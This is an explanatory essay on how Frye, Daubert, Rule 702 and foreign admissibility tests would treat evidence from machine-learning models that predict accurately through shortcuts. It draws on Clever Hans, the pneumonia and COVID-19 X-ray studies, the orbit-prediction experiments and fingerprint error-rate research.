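# Admissibility Tests for Evidence from Models That Predict Without Understanding

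## What a court decides when it admits expert evidence

Judges use admissibility tests to decide whether a court may hear an expert's opinion. Ordinary witnesses report what they saw and heard, but experts may also give opinions, such as on the cause of an illness or the source of a bloodstain, because they know things that jurors do not. Jurors who lack the knowledge to form such an opinion usually also lack the knowledge to check it, so courts in common-law countries require the opinion to pass some test of reliability or expertise before a jury hears it. The best-known tests are American, Frye (1923) and Daubert (1993), named after the cases that produced them.

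Judges devised these tests with human witnesses in mind, but much evidence now comes from machines. *Machine Learning Evidence*, a 2019 law-review comment by Nutter, gives radar guns, breathalyzers and DNA-analysis software as examples. Machine-learning models, which infer their own rules from large amounts of data, add a further difficulty because often nobody can explain how a model reached a particular answer. The model may still be right nearly every time. It may also be right for a bad reason, because some incidental feature of the data happened to correlate with the correct answer. How the legal tests treat such a model depends on what they measure.

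### Admissibility and weight

The judge decides whether a piece of evidence is admissible, meaning whether the fact-finder (the jury, or the judge in a trial without one) may consider it. If it is admitted, the fact-finder decides its weight, meaning how much it counts.

Whether a flaw affects the admissibility of expert testimony or only its weight can decide a case. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for federal judges, cites *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2019). Two experts attributed a man's mesothelioma to asbestos dust that his father had brought home on his work clothes. Neither expert knew how much asbestos the father had been exposed to at work, or whether the son had breathed any. A federal appeals court held that the opinions lacked a sufficient basis, and the railroad won without a trial. If the experts had known the exposure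 levels and merely overlooked a study or two, the flaw would have affected only the weight of their testimony. The jury would have heard them, and the railroad's lawyers could have raised the missing studies in cross-examination.

Judges have a duty to screen expert evidence, which lawyers call gatekeeping. In US federal courts, the party offering the expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge does not have to make a finding unless the other side objects. The judge decides whether the testimony is reliable, not whether it is true. The official commentary, printed with the rule in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), adopts an appeals court's remark that the requirement of reliability "is lower than the merits standard of correctness". Two experts who contradict each other may therefore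 both testify.

The phrase "more likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable. The rule sets no minimum accuracy for a reliable method, so a judge who is certain that a test errs once in every ten uses must still decide whether that is good enough.

### From Frye to Rule 702

The Frye case arose from a lie detector test. James Alphonso Frye stood trial for murder in Washington, D.C., after retracting a confession, and his lawyers wanted the jury to hear from William Moulton Marston, the psychologist who had tested his honesty. *Frye's Backstory* (2014) recounts Marston's part in the case. His test tracked systolic blood pressure under questioning, on the theory that lying takes effort, unlike telling the truth, and that the effort shows in the blood pressure. According to the theory, a liar's pressure climbs as the questions approach the vital points,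 while a truthful person's starts high, out of fear of the examination itself, and gradually falls. The trial judge refused to admit the testimony, then rejected the defense's offer to have the test run in front of the jury.

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeals court affirmed the conviction in a very short opinion. Justice Van Orsdel wrote that a scientific principle must be "sufficiently established to have gained general acceptance in the particular field", and that the blood-pressure test had not yet gained that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. The judges took the theory as the defense described it and considered whether others in those fields accepted it. They did not discuss how often the test caught liars or cleared honest people.

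General acceptance was the dominant American test for the next seventy years. Judges needed little scientific knowledge to apply it and could, as the National Academies manual puts it, "essentially count heads". In New York, the test applies only to novel scientific evidence, according to Aguiar's *An Analysis of the Frye Standard*.

The Supreme Court replaced it for the federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects when their mothers took it during pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, on the drug's chemical structure and on a fresh analysis of existing epidemiological studies, and the trial court excluded them because scientists did not generally accept these as ways of proving causation. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since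 1975, had not adopted Frye. Trial judges were now to assess for themselves whether scientific testimony was reliable, with the help of four factors:

- whether anyone has tested the technique or theory, or could test it;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error, along with the standards that control its use;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

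Some lists, including the manual's, have five factors because they separate the error rate from the standards. No factor is decisive, and judges may add others. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting on this point, complained that the majority was making judges into "amateur scientists".

Reliable science must also bear on the question in dispute, a requirement that the Court called "fit". In the Court's example, astronomy can establish that the moon was full on a given night, which helps a jury that needs to know how dark it was. The same fact does not help a jury decide whether somebody was likely to behave irrationally that night, unless there is good evidence that full moons have such an effect.

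The Supreme Court left it to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to apply its test to the Bendectin experts, and the Ninth Circuit rejected them again in 1995. Because the experts had done their research for the lawsuit, the judges expected them to "explain precisely how they went about reaching their conclusions" and to point to some objective source in support. The court said it had received only "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability".

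Two more Supreme Court decisions complete what lawyers call the Daubert trilogy. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion when the analytical gap between it and the data is too wide and only the expert's assertion connects them. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended gatekeeping from scientific testimony to all expert testimony, including that of a perfume tester who works from experience alone.

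An amendment of 2000 wrote the trilogy into Rule 702, and a further amendment took effect in December 2023. The party offering an expert must now show the court that, more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the fact-finder to understand the evidence or to settle a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
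- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the particular case.

In 2023, the rule-makers wrote the burden of proof into the text because many courts were treating defects under (b) and (d) as matters of weight and leaving them to the jury, even though the burden already applied. They also reworded (d), which used to require that the expert had "reliably applied" the method. The judge now looks at the opinion itself and excludes it if it goes further than the method can support.

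In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), the rule-making committee's reporter traces the amendment to a 2016 telephone call from Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a White House science council's review of forensic evidence. The reporter then drafted a separate rule for forensic witnesses, which would have required empirical studies showing that a witness's method was "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate for its intended use". The committee rejected the draft, partly over how to define "forensic" and partly over why only forensic experts should face such a rule. (The draft was numbered 707, which the committee has since reused for a proposal on machine-generated evidence.) The committee did keep a passage of commentary advising judges to obtain, where possible, an estimate of a forensic method's error rate.

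Commentators disagree about whether appeals courts are following the amendment. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, wrote that they were broadly beginning to do so in the summer of 2025, and highlighted the Federal Circuit's full-court ruling in *EcoFactor v. Google*. A year later, Reason's *The Second Circuit's Problematic Rule 702 Analysis in its Recent Tylenol Decision* (2026) criticized a ruling by another appeals court.

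State courts choose their own test. Most have adopted some version of Daubert, and six states still apply Frye: California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington. Published lists disagree about some states. LexVisio's *The States of Daubert After Florida* (2019) omits California from the Frye states and lists it as having a modified Daubert test. ALFA International's *Daubert Standard* places California under general acceptance, with an added check that an opinion's foundations are of a type on which experts reasonably rely. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Admissibility of Expert Testimony Chart* (2018) still listed Maryland as a Frye state after an update in March 2026, although Maryland's highest court had adopted Daubert by four votes to three in August 2020, as Crowell & Moring's *Maryland Joins "Supermajority" of States Adopting Daubert Standard* (2020) reported.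 A state that adopts Daubert does not always adopt the whole trilogy. Alaska, for example, declined to follow Kumho, according to NCJI's *Evidence Standards by State* (2024).

### England and Wales, Canada and Australia

Criminal courts in England and Wales admit expert opinion that has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. The Criminal Practice Directions, which the senior judiciary issues, list factors for a judge to consider, including the quality of the data, the validity of the methods that produced them, the margin of uncertainty in any test result, and whether the expert has explained how safe an inference is. They also list defects that count against an opinion, such as an unjustifiable assumption or a hypothesis that nobody has properly tested. Most of this comes from a draft statute that the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, proposed in 2011 and Parliament never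 enacted.

In *R. v. Mohan* (1994), the Supreme Court of Canada set four basic conditions for admitting expert opinion. The opinion must be relevant and necessary to the fact-finder, no other rule may exclude it, and the expert must be properly qualified. "Necessary" is a stricter standard than the American "will help". Novel science must also pass a reliability test, for which the Court adopted the Daubert factors in *R. v. J.-L.J.* (2000). Since *White Burgess* (2015), a judge who finds all the conditions met must still weigh the benefit of hearing the opinion against the risk that it will mislead the jury or take up too much of the trial.

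Australia's test differs from the others. Section 79 of the Evidence Act 1995, which applies in the federal courts and in states that have adopted the same text, allows an opinion "wholly or substantially based on" specialised knowledge that the witness has gained from training, study or experience. The section does not mention reliability, and in *R v Tang* (2006) a New South Wales appeal court warned against reading a reliability requirement into it. The judge instead examines the link between the knowledge and the opinion. In *Honeysett v The Queen* (2014), an anatomist had compared security footage of a robber with images of the accused and found several bodily features in common. The High Court ruled the opinion inadmissible because it came from looking at the pictures, which the jurors could do for themselves, rather than from knowledge of anatomy. Australian judges must also exclude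 prosecution evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice outweighs its value.

### Being right and showing how

A judge might trust a method because it has a record of right answers, or because someone can explain how it reaches them. Most of the tests draw on both grounds without separating them.

| Test | Parts that concern how often the method is right | Parts that concern how it reaches its answer |
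|---|---|---|
| Frye | None directly | Acceptance of the underlying scientific principle |
| Daubert and Rule 702 | Testing; rate of error | Sufficient data (b); reliable application (d); no analytical gap |
| England and Wales (criminal) | Margin of uncertainty in results | Soundness of assumptions; safety of the inference |
| Canada | Testing and error rate, for novel science | Scrutiny of the theory behind novel science |
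| Australia | None in section 79 | Link from specialised knowledge to the opinion |

Some elements of the tests are hard to classify because they could concern either how well a method works or why it works. Scientists may accept a method because they understand it or because it keeps working, and a peer reviewer may check the theory, the results or both. Rule 702(c), the central part of the American test, can also be read both ways, because "reliable principles and methods" could mean methods with a good record or methods that make sense. The official notes in the U.S. Code support both readings. In its 2023 note, the committee recommended studies of "how often the method produces accurate results". In its 2000 note, it called for testimony that was "properly grounded, well-reasoned, and not speculative", and required a witness who relies mainly on experience to explain how that experience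 leads to the conclusion. Courts treat such notes as guidance but are not bound by them.

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), which the National Academies manual discusses at length, the Sixth Circuit held a program's output admissible largely because of the program's track record. Prosecutors wanted to connect a man to a gun through a mixture of several people's DNA on its handle. A program called STRmix had produced a likelihood ratio of 49 million to one, meaning that the DNA evidence was 49 million times more probable if he had contributed to the mixture than if he had not. The trial judge excluded the result as unreliable, but the Sixth Circuit reversed after considering each of the Daubert factors. Scientists had tested STRmix on laboratory-made mixtures of known origin, and it had correctly excluded non-contributors 99.1 percent of the time. More than fifty peer-reviewed articles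 dealt with it, forensic laboratories had standards for using such software, and the FBI used it. Almost all of this concerns the program's performance and standing, but the court did not have to rule on software that nobody could explain, because STRmix applies a published statistical model that a specialist can follow.

Nutter expected courts to admit such software too, arguing that machine-learning evidence would "surely meet the requirements" of Rule 702 and that the jury would weigh the fact that nobody can explain a given output. Past practice supports this argument, since courts had long admitted machine evidence whose workings neither judge nor jury fully understood. But the argument predates the 2023 amendment, which was meant to stop judges from leaving defects of basis and application to the jury. If Rule 702(c) and (d) require an explanation, its absence is such a defect, and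 the judge should exclude the evidence. If an explanation is only one way of proving reliability, a long enough record of correct answers might be sufficient instead.

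## How a predictor can be accurate without understanding

A method can produce a record of correct answers without knowledge of the subject, so whether the record shows that the method is reliable depends on what else could have produced it. Psychologists faced this question in 1904, when a horse in Berlin seemed to do arithmetic.

### Clever Hans

The horse, Hans, belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had trained him by rewarding him with bread and carrots. Hans appeared to add, read, spell, know the calendar and recognize musical notes, and he tapped out most of his answers with his right forefoot. Von Osten charged no admission and let other people question the horse. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks. They found no deliberate signals and no unintended signals of a kind they knew, and they recommended further study.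 One of them, the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then began a longer investigation, and his colleague Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, tested the horse both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present knew it. Hans was shown cards with numerals on them and tapped the right number in 98 percent of 42 tests when the questioner had seen the card, and in 8 percent of 49 tests when nobody had. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the totals, he got 29 right.

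Tests with large blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. He answered correctly in 89 percent of the tests in which he could see the questioner, and in 6 percent of those in which he certainly could not. Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number he expected, von Osten's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements without knowing it.

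Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. If he stooped to write a note, Hans started tapping although nobody had asked a question.

When the questioner knew the answer, Hans was right at least 90 percent of the time in nearly every series. Under the usual conditions of his performances, he would have passed output validation, which means judging a predictor only by comparing its outputs with known answers. Pfungst changed those conditions and found that Hans did not understand the questions.

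### Secret, opaque, untheorised and spurious

People who complain that they cannot tell how a predictor works may mean any of four things. The predictor is *secret* if someone could explain it but will not. It is *opaque* if the people who must rely on it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. It is *untheorised* if its features (the pieces of information it uses) were chosen only because they correlate with the answer, with no account of why they should matter. It is *spurious* if its features correlate with the answer in the available data but have no stable connection to that answer.

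Even Hans's owner did not know how the horse got his answers. The mare Rosa, a rival act in a Berlin variety theatre, responded to a secret signal from her exhibitor. He stood upright while she tapped and bent forward when he wanted her to stop, which the audience could not see from the front. Both animals used a spurious feature, a person's posture, which indicates the right answer only if that person knows it.

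None of the four conditions implies any of the others, since each can occur alone:

- **Secret.** The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, labelled a large collection of chest X-rays with proprietary software, which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, describe. It applies handcrafted rules to the radiologists' written reports. An outsider may have no access to the rules, but the programmers could explain each one, and the rules depend on what medical words mean.
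- **Opaque.** A computer weather forecast applies published laws of physics to measurements of the atmosphere. Nobody can follow the billions of arithmetical steps that lead to rain on Thursday.
- **Untheorised.** Animal breeders predicted the traits of offspring from patterns they had noticed, long before Mendel's work on heredity. Their rules were simple and worked from one generation to the next, but they could not say why.
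- **Spurious.** Zech and colleagues built a rule that ranks patients' risk of pneumonia solely by which of two hospital systems took the X-ray. Anyone can follow it, and the researchers could explain why it worked: one of the two had far more pneumonia, probably in part because it X-rayed many inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The rule is useless for comparing patients within one hospital.

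The conditions often occur together. The neural network that Zech and colleagues trained to detect pneumonia had a published design, but it was both opaque and untheorised, with 6,963,081 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but disclosing seven million numbers would not make such a network less opaque. An experimenter can investigate whether the network is also spurious without following its calculation, as Pfungst did with Hans.

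### How a model learns a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) traced many failures of machine learning to a single problem they called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a convenient correlate of the answer instead of learning what its makers intended. They suggested that animals and people may be prone to it too. Some researchers call shortcut learning "Clever Hans" behaviour, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats the two terms as equivalent.

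In a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, it can happen as follows:

1. Developers collect X-rays that already carry a label, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most of the pneumonia cases happen to come from one hospital, where technicians place a distinctive metal marker in the corner of the picture.
2. The model gives each picture a probability of pneumonia, and the training program computes the *loss*, a measure of how badly those probabilities match the labels. A common formula is L = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ, where n is the number of pictures and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label of picture i.
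3. The program adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers L. The formula contains only the probabilities, so an improvement that comes from the metal marker counts exactly as much as one that comes from the lungs. The marker always looks the same and pneumonia does not, so the marker is often easier to learn.
4. Once the marker accounts for most of the labels, little loss remains, and the program has little reason to make the model sensitive to signs of disease.

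Developers then test the model on pictures held back from training. These usually come from the same collection, so the marker predicts their labels too. The test score therefore overstates how well the model will do elsewhere, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains. Such a test does reveal ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training examples, because the held-back pictures lack those peculiarities.

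### Horses, hospitals and COVID-19

The best-known machine counterpart of Hans is an image classifier described in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper compares this classifier, which used an older technique called Fisher vectors, with a deep neural network on a public set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognized horses with excellent accuracy. Heatmaps showed which parts of a picture had contributed most to each decision. For the neural network these were the horse and its rider, but for the Fisher vector model the main area was often the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source.

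To check the heatmaps, the researchers edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector model's score for "horse" but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The neural network had a different shortcut, for aeroplanes. It was sensitive to the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. This padding is usually plain blue around an aeroplane. The researchers missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps by eye and found it only with an automated search.

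Zech and colleagues found a more consequential shortcut in medicine. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from each of the other two sources. The researchers scored their models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

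A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the higher score came from telling the two sources apart. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, while a rule that ignored the image and used only the hospital scored 0.861 on the two sources combined. Another network, trained to name the hospital system, was right for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal markers helped it, but it could also identify the hospital system from most regions of an image without them.

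The researchers then created the problem deliberately by assembling sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5 percent of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the sources.

| Pneumonia rate in the training set | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
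| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the source predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on the internal test, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise, and chance could explain why the lower two fall below 0.732. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 0.899 and 0.641.

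In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained models to detect the disease on chest X-rays, often taking all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the two collections then matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. When they tested the models on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. Performance also dropped sharply when they trained models on the Spanish images and tested them on the others, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

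DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the small letters or tokens that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. In one pair of images, giving the COVID-negative image the marker from the positive one multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The team audited hundreds of models and found the same weakness in simple and complex ones. Janizek told Physics World that changing the architecture had made little difference, but better data had made a large one (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues independently found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on unfamiliar ones (*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, 2021).

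Testing a model on images from a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues pointed out that the patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a model could exploit that difference in either one. They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

### Later work

The models described so far all learned from labelled examples. Many newer systems instead start from a *foundation model*, which learns general features from a very large dataset, often without task-specific labels, and which developers then adapt to many uses. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; journal version 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues showed that this approach does not remove the problem. They built a COVID-19 classifier on top of a medical foundation model. Its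 accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6 percent. It classified every NIH image correctly, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40 percent of the other source's images of patients without the disease. The foundation model represented X-rays as similar partly because they had similar text on them, a flaw that any other classifier built on the same model could inherit.

The same researchers studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects. It missed 4 percent of defective products in the original test. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, it missed 26 percent, because it had relied on fine-grained noise that the new method removed.

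*Beyond Classification* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as a critical failure mode in medical image analysis, but researchers have become more careful about what counts as proof of it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes cues that one can detect inside a model from cues that the model relies on. The review cites a study of 20 pathology foundation models in which several of the models grouped tissue images from 34 medical centres more by centre than by biology. This grouping does not by itself prove that a diagnosis depends on the centre. To prove that, an experimenter has to change the suspected cue, keep the medical content the same and see whether the prediction changes.

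### Two models and a misleading test

A test can favour the wrong model. Suppose that half of all patients have a disease. Model A predicts from a hospital marker alone, which agrees with the diagnosis in 90 percent of the test scans. Model B predicts from the lungs and is right in 85 percent of scans at any hospital. Model A therefore scores higher on the test, and a larger test at the same hospitals would only make that result more certain.

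Model A is right as often as the marker agrees with the diagnosis. Suppose that at another hospital the marker is unrelated to the disease, a share m of scans carry the marker, and a share p of patients are ill. The marker and the diagnosis then agree in a share mp + (1 − m)(1 − p) of scans. When p = 0.5, this share is 0.5 for any m, so A is right half the time, while B is still right in 85 percent of scans.

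Now let s be the share of future scans that come from hospitals where the marker works as it did in the test, and suppose that it is uninformative at all the others. Then:

accuracy of A = 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.4s

accuracy of B = 0.85

A is the better choice only if s is greater than 0.875, meaning that more than seven in eight future scans come from hospitals like those in the test. If half of them do, A is right 70 percent of the time. Because s cannot be estimated from the test score, even two models with equal test scores may differ in accuracy on future scans. The models of Zech and colleagues behaved much like A and B. The one with the most lopsided training data scored 0.899 on the internal test, against 0.739 for a comparison model, but did no better in Indiana, where it scored 0.641 and the comparison model scored 0.732.

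### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model may also predict well in unfamiliar cases, without relying on a spurious feature, and still not have learned why its predictions come true. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

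The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, which says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the model had learned this law, the researchers trained it further on examples of the force, then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The program found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

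The results were similar for the board game Othello. Models that almost always predicted legal moves often failed to reconstruct the board, but their incorrect boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the correct one. The models had learned only as much about the position as their training task required.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the result to how Vafa and colleagues had set up their model. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues changed how the model represented positions, added noise during training and varied how many past positions it could use. When the model could use only the last two positions, its internal activity encoded the forces almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). When it could use a hundred, it instead encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit, which is how the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described orbits before Newton explained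 them. This second model made more accurate long-range predictions because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise, so choosing the model that predicted orbits more accurately would have meant choosing the one without Newton's law. The experiment shows that the first model encodes the forces but does not establish that it uses them.

### A testable meaning of "understanding"

The word "understanding" can suggest consciousness or insight, which no court could measure in a model. Here it means something narrower. A predictor understands its subject to the extent that:

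- it stays accurate when someone removes or reverses the incidental correlations in the data it learned from;
- it can answer new kinds of question about the same subject after seeing only a few examples.

Hans and the Fisher vector model fail the first test. The orbit model of Vafa and colleagues did well on unfamiliar solar systems but fails the second test, because it could not work out the forces from the orbits. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and a model can have it even if no one can follow its calculations.

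One might object that understanding in this sense is only accuracy over a wider range of cases. The tests with Pfungst's blinders, the edited photographs and the Indiana X-rays each produced a count of right and wrong answers. If so, a judge who asks whether a model understands its subject is asking for its error rate over that wider range, and the word "understands" adds nothing.

The objection is largely correct about the definition, but it leaves open which cases to count. No one can test a predictor under every condition, and choosing the conditions that matter requires some idea of what the predictor might be relying on. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might then do well at every hospital, as long as the test images included treated patients,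 and fail on the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Adding more hospitals would not expose the fault, because someone would have to think of the tube and test the model on patients without one.

The second part of the definition is more open to dispute. Liu and colleagues argue that prediction is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, and speculate that only a model that captures the underlying mechanism can predict well in situations radically unlike its training data. But a user who only wants to know where a planet will be next month does not need to know the force on it, and in their own experiment the ellipse-fitting model predicted the planet's position better. Similarly, people rely on detection dogs without expecting them to know chemistry. A predictor's failure to answer other questions counts against it only if that failure makes errors more likely on the question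 at hand.

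## Reliability as a measured error rate

If a predictor's lack of understanding matters only when it leads to more errors on the question at hand, a court could measure the errors instead of assessing understanding. The best argument for this approach, called output validation, starts with what jurors need. A juror who hears that two fingerprints match has to decide how much to change her mind. That depends on how often the method reports a match when both prints come from the same finger, and how often it does so when they come from different fingers. Researchers can measure both rates by testing the method on prints whose sources they know. They can't derive either rate from a theory of why the method works. Marston had a theory about lying and blood pressure, for example, but nobody could have used it to calculate how many truthful people his test would misclassify as liars.

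Jennifer Mnookin, a law professor, argued in *Of Black Boxes, Instruments, and Experts* (2012) that judges assessing forensic science should "privilege testing over explanation". In her view, validating a technique with proper experiments matters more than having an expert who can describe it or explain the theory behind it. Philosophers who defend a similar view of algorithms call it computational reliabilism.

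Experts' accounts of their reasoning give this argument some support. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) describes research by FBI scientists on how fingerprint examiners make decisions. In more than 90 percent of identifications, the examiners changed the features they had marked on the crime-scene print after seeing the apparently matching one, and added features more often than they removed them. An examiner who later lists the shared features to justify the match is therefore citing some that she noticed only because she was looking for them.

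Long experience cannot replace testing, because examiners rarely learn whether their answers in real cases were right. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the unit had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. That rate is accurate only if the unit had learned of every mistake it made.

### Foundational validity

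PCAST, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, was the White House council whose review led to Eric Lander's telephone call to the rule-makers. It turned the case for testing into a standard for forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprints, bullets and bite marks. A method has *foundational validity* if empirical studies have shown three things about it, at measured levels that suit its intended use:

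- It is repeatable, meaning that an examiner who analyses the same samples again gets the same result with a known probability.
- It is reproducible, meaning that different examiners get the same result from the same samples with a known probability.
- It is accurate, meaning that examiners are right with known probabilities, both when the samples share a source and when they do not.

PCAST intended foundational validity to correspond to the "reliable principles and methods" of Rule 702(c), so it read that phrase to mean methods with a good record. It paired Rule 702(d) with validity as applied, which concerns how the method is used in a particular case. It left decisions about admissibility to the courts.

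How to test a method depends on whether it relies on human judgment. Analysis of DNA from one person follows a fixed procedure, so scientists can check each step separately. A fingerprint examiner decides which features matter and how much similarity is enough, and nobody can check those decisions from outside. PCAST concluded that researchers must treat such a method as a black box in the examiner's head and test only its answers. A neural network runs without human judgment, so it would count as objective by PCAST's definition. But checking its arithmetic step by step would not show how often it is right, so in practice it needs the same kind of test as the examiner.

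A black-box study works as follows:

1. Researchers assemble pairs of samples whose origins they know. Some pairs share a source and some do not, and they should be about as difficult as the samples in real cases.
2. Many examiners judge the pairs. Neither they nor the people they deal with during the study know the answers.
3. For each pair, an examiner reports an identification (same source), an exclusion (different sources) or an inconclusive result.
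4. The researchers calculate the *false positive rate*, which is the share of different-source pairs that examiners wrongly identified, and the *sensitivity*, which is the share of same-source pairs that they correctly identified.

PCAST also wanted researchers to fix their analysis plan in advance and have no stake in the result, and it wanted separate groups to reach similar findings. The FBI (2016) replied that PCAST had invented these criteria, had not shown that scientists accepted them, and had not specified how many studies were enough. The last complaint was fair, since PCAST accepted fingerprint analysis based on two studies but found that firearms analysis fell short because it had only one. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* treats validity as a matter of degree, which avoids drawing a line between one study and two, but a judge must still draw a line somewhere because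 evidence is either admitted or excluded.

### Fingerprints

The FBI ran the first large test of fingerprint examiners about a century after courts began to rely on them. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair combined a latent print, the kind left accidentally at a crime scene, with a print taken from a known person. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. To make the other 224 difficult, the researchers searched a database of 58 million people for prints that closely resembled the latent one.

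The examiner first saw only the latent print and decided whether it was clear enough to use. If it was, the software showed the second print and recorded the examiner's conclusion. Examiners wrongly matched 6 of 4,083 different-source pairs, or 0.1 percent. They wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of same-source pairs, and 85 percent of examiners wrongly excluded at least one pair.

No two examiners made the same false identification, so Ulery and colleagues expected that a second examiner, unaware of the first one's conclusion, would catch most of these errors. About seven months later, the team retested 75 of the examiners. It gave four of the pairs that had led to false identifications back to the examiners who had made those errors, and none of them repeated the mistake. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, says the 2011 study had an immediate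 and lasting impact in the courts.

A study by the Miami-Dade police found a much higher rate, with 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 4.2 percent. The researchers thought that 35 of the 42 were probably clerical errors, but PCAST refused to remove errors after the fact. It reported that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 18, compared with 1 in 306 for the FBI study. The Miami-Dade figure is above 5 percent, and PCAST's appendix says that a reliable method should certainly have a false positive rate below that level. PCAST still declared fingerprint analysis foundationally valid, provided that jurors heard both studies' figures.

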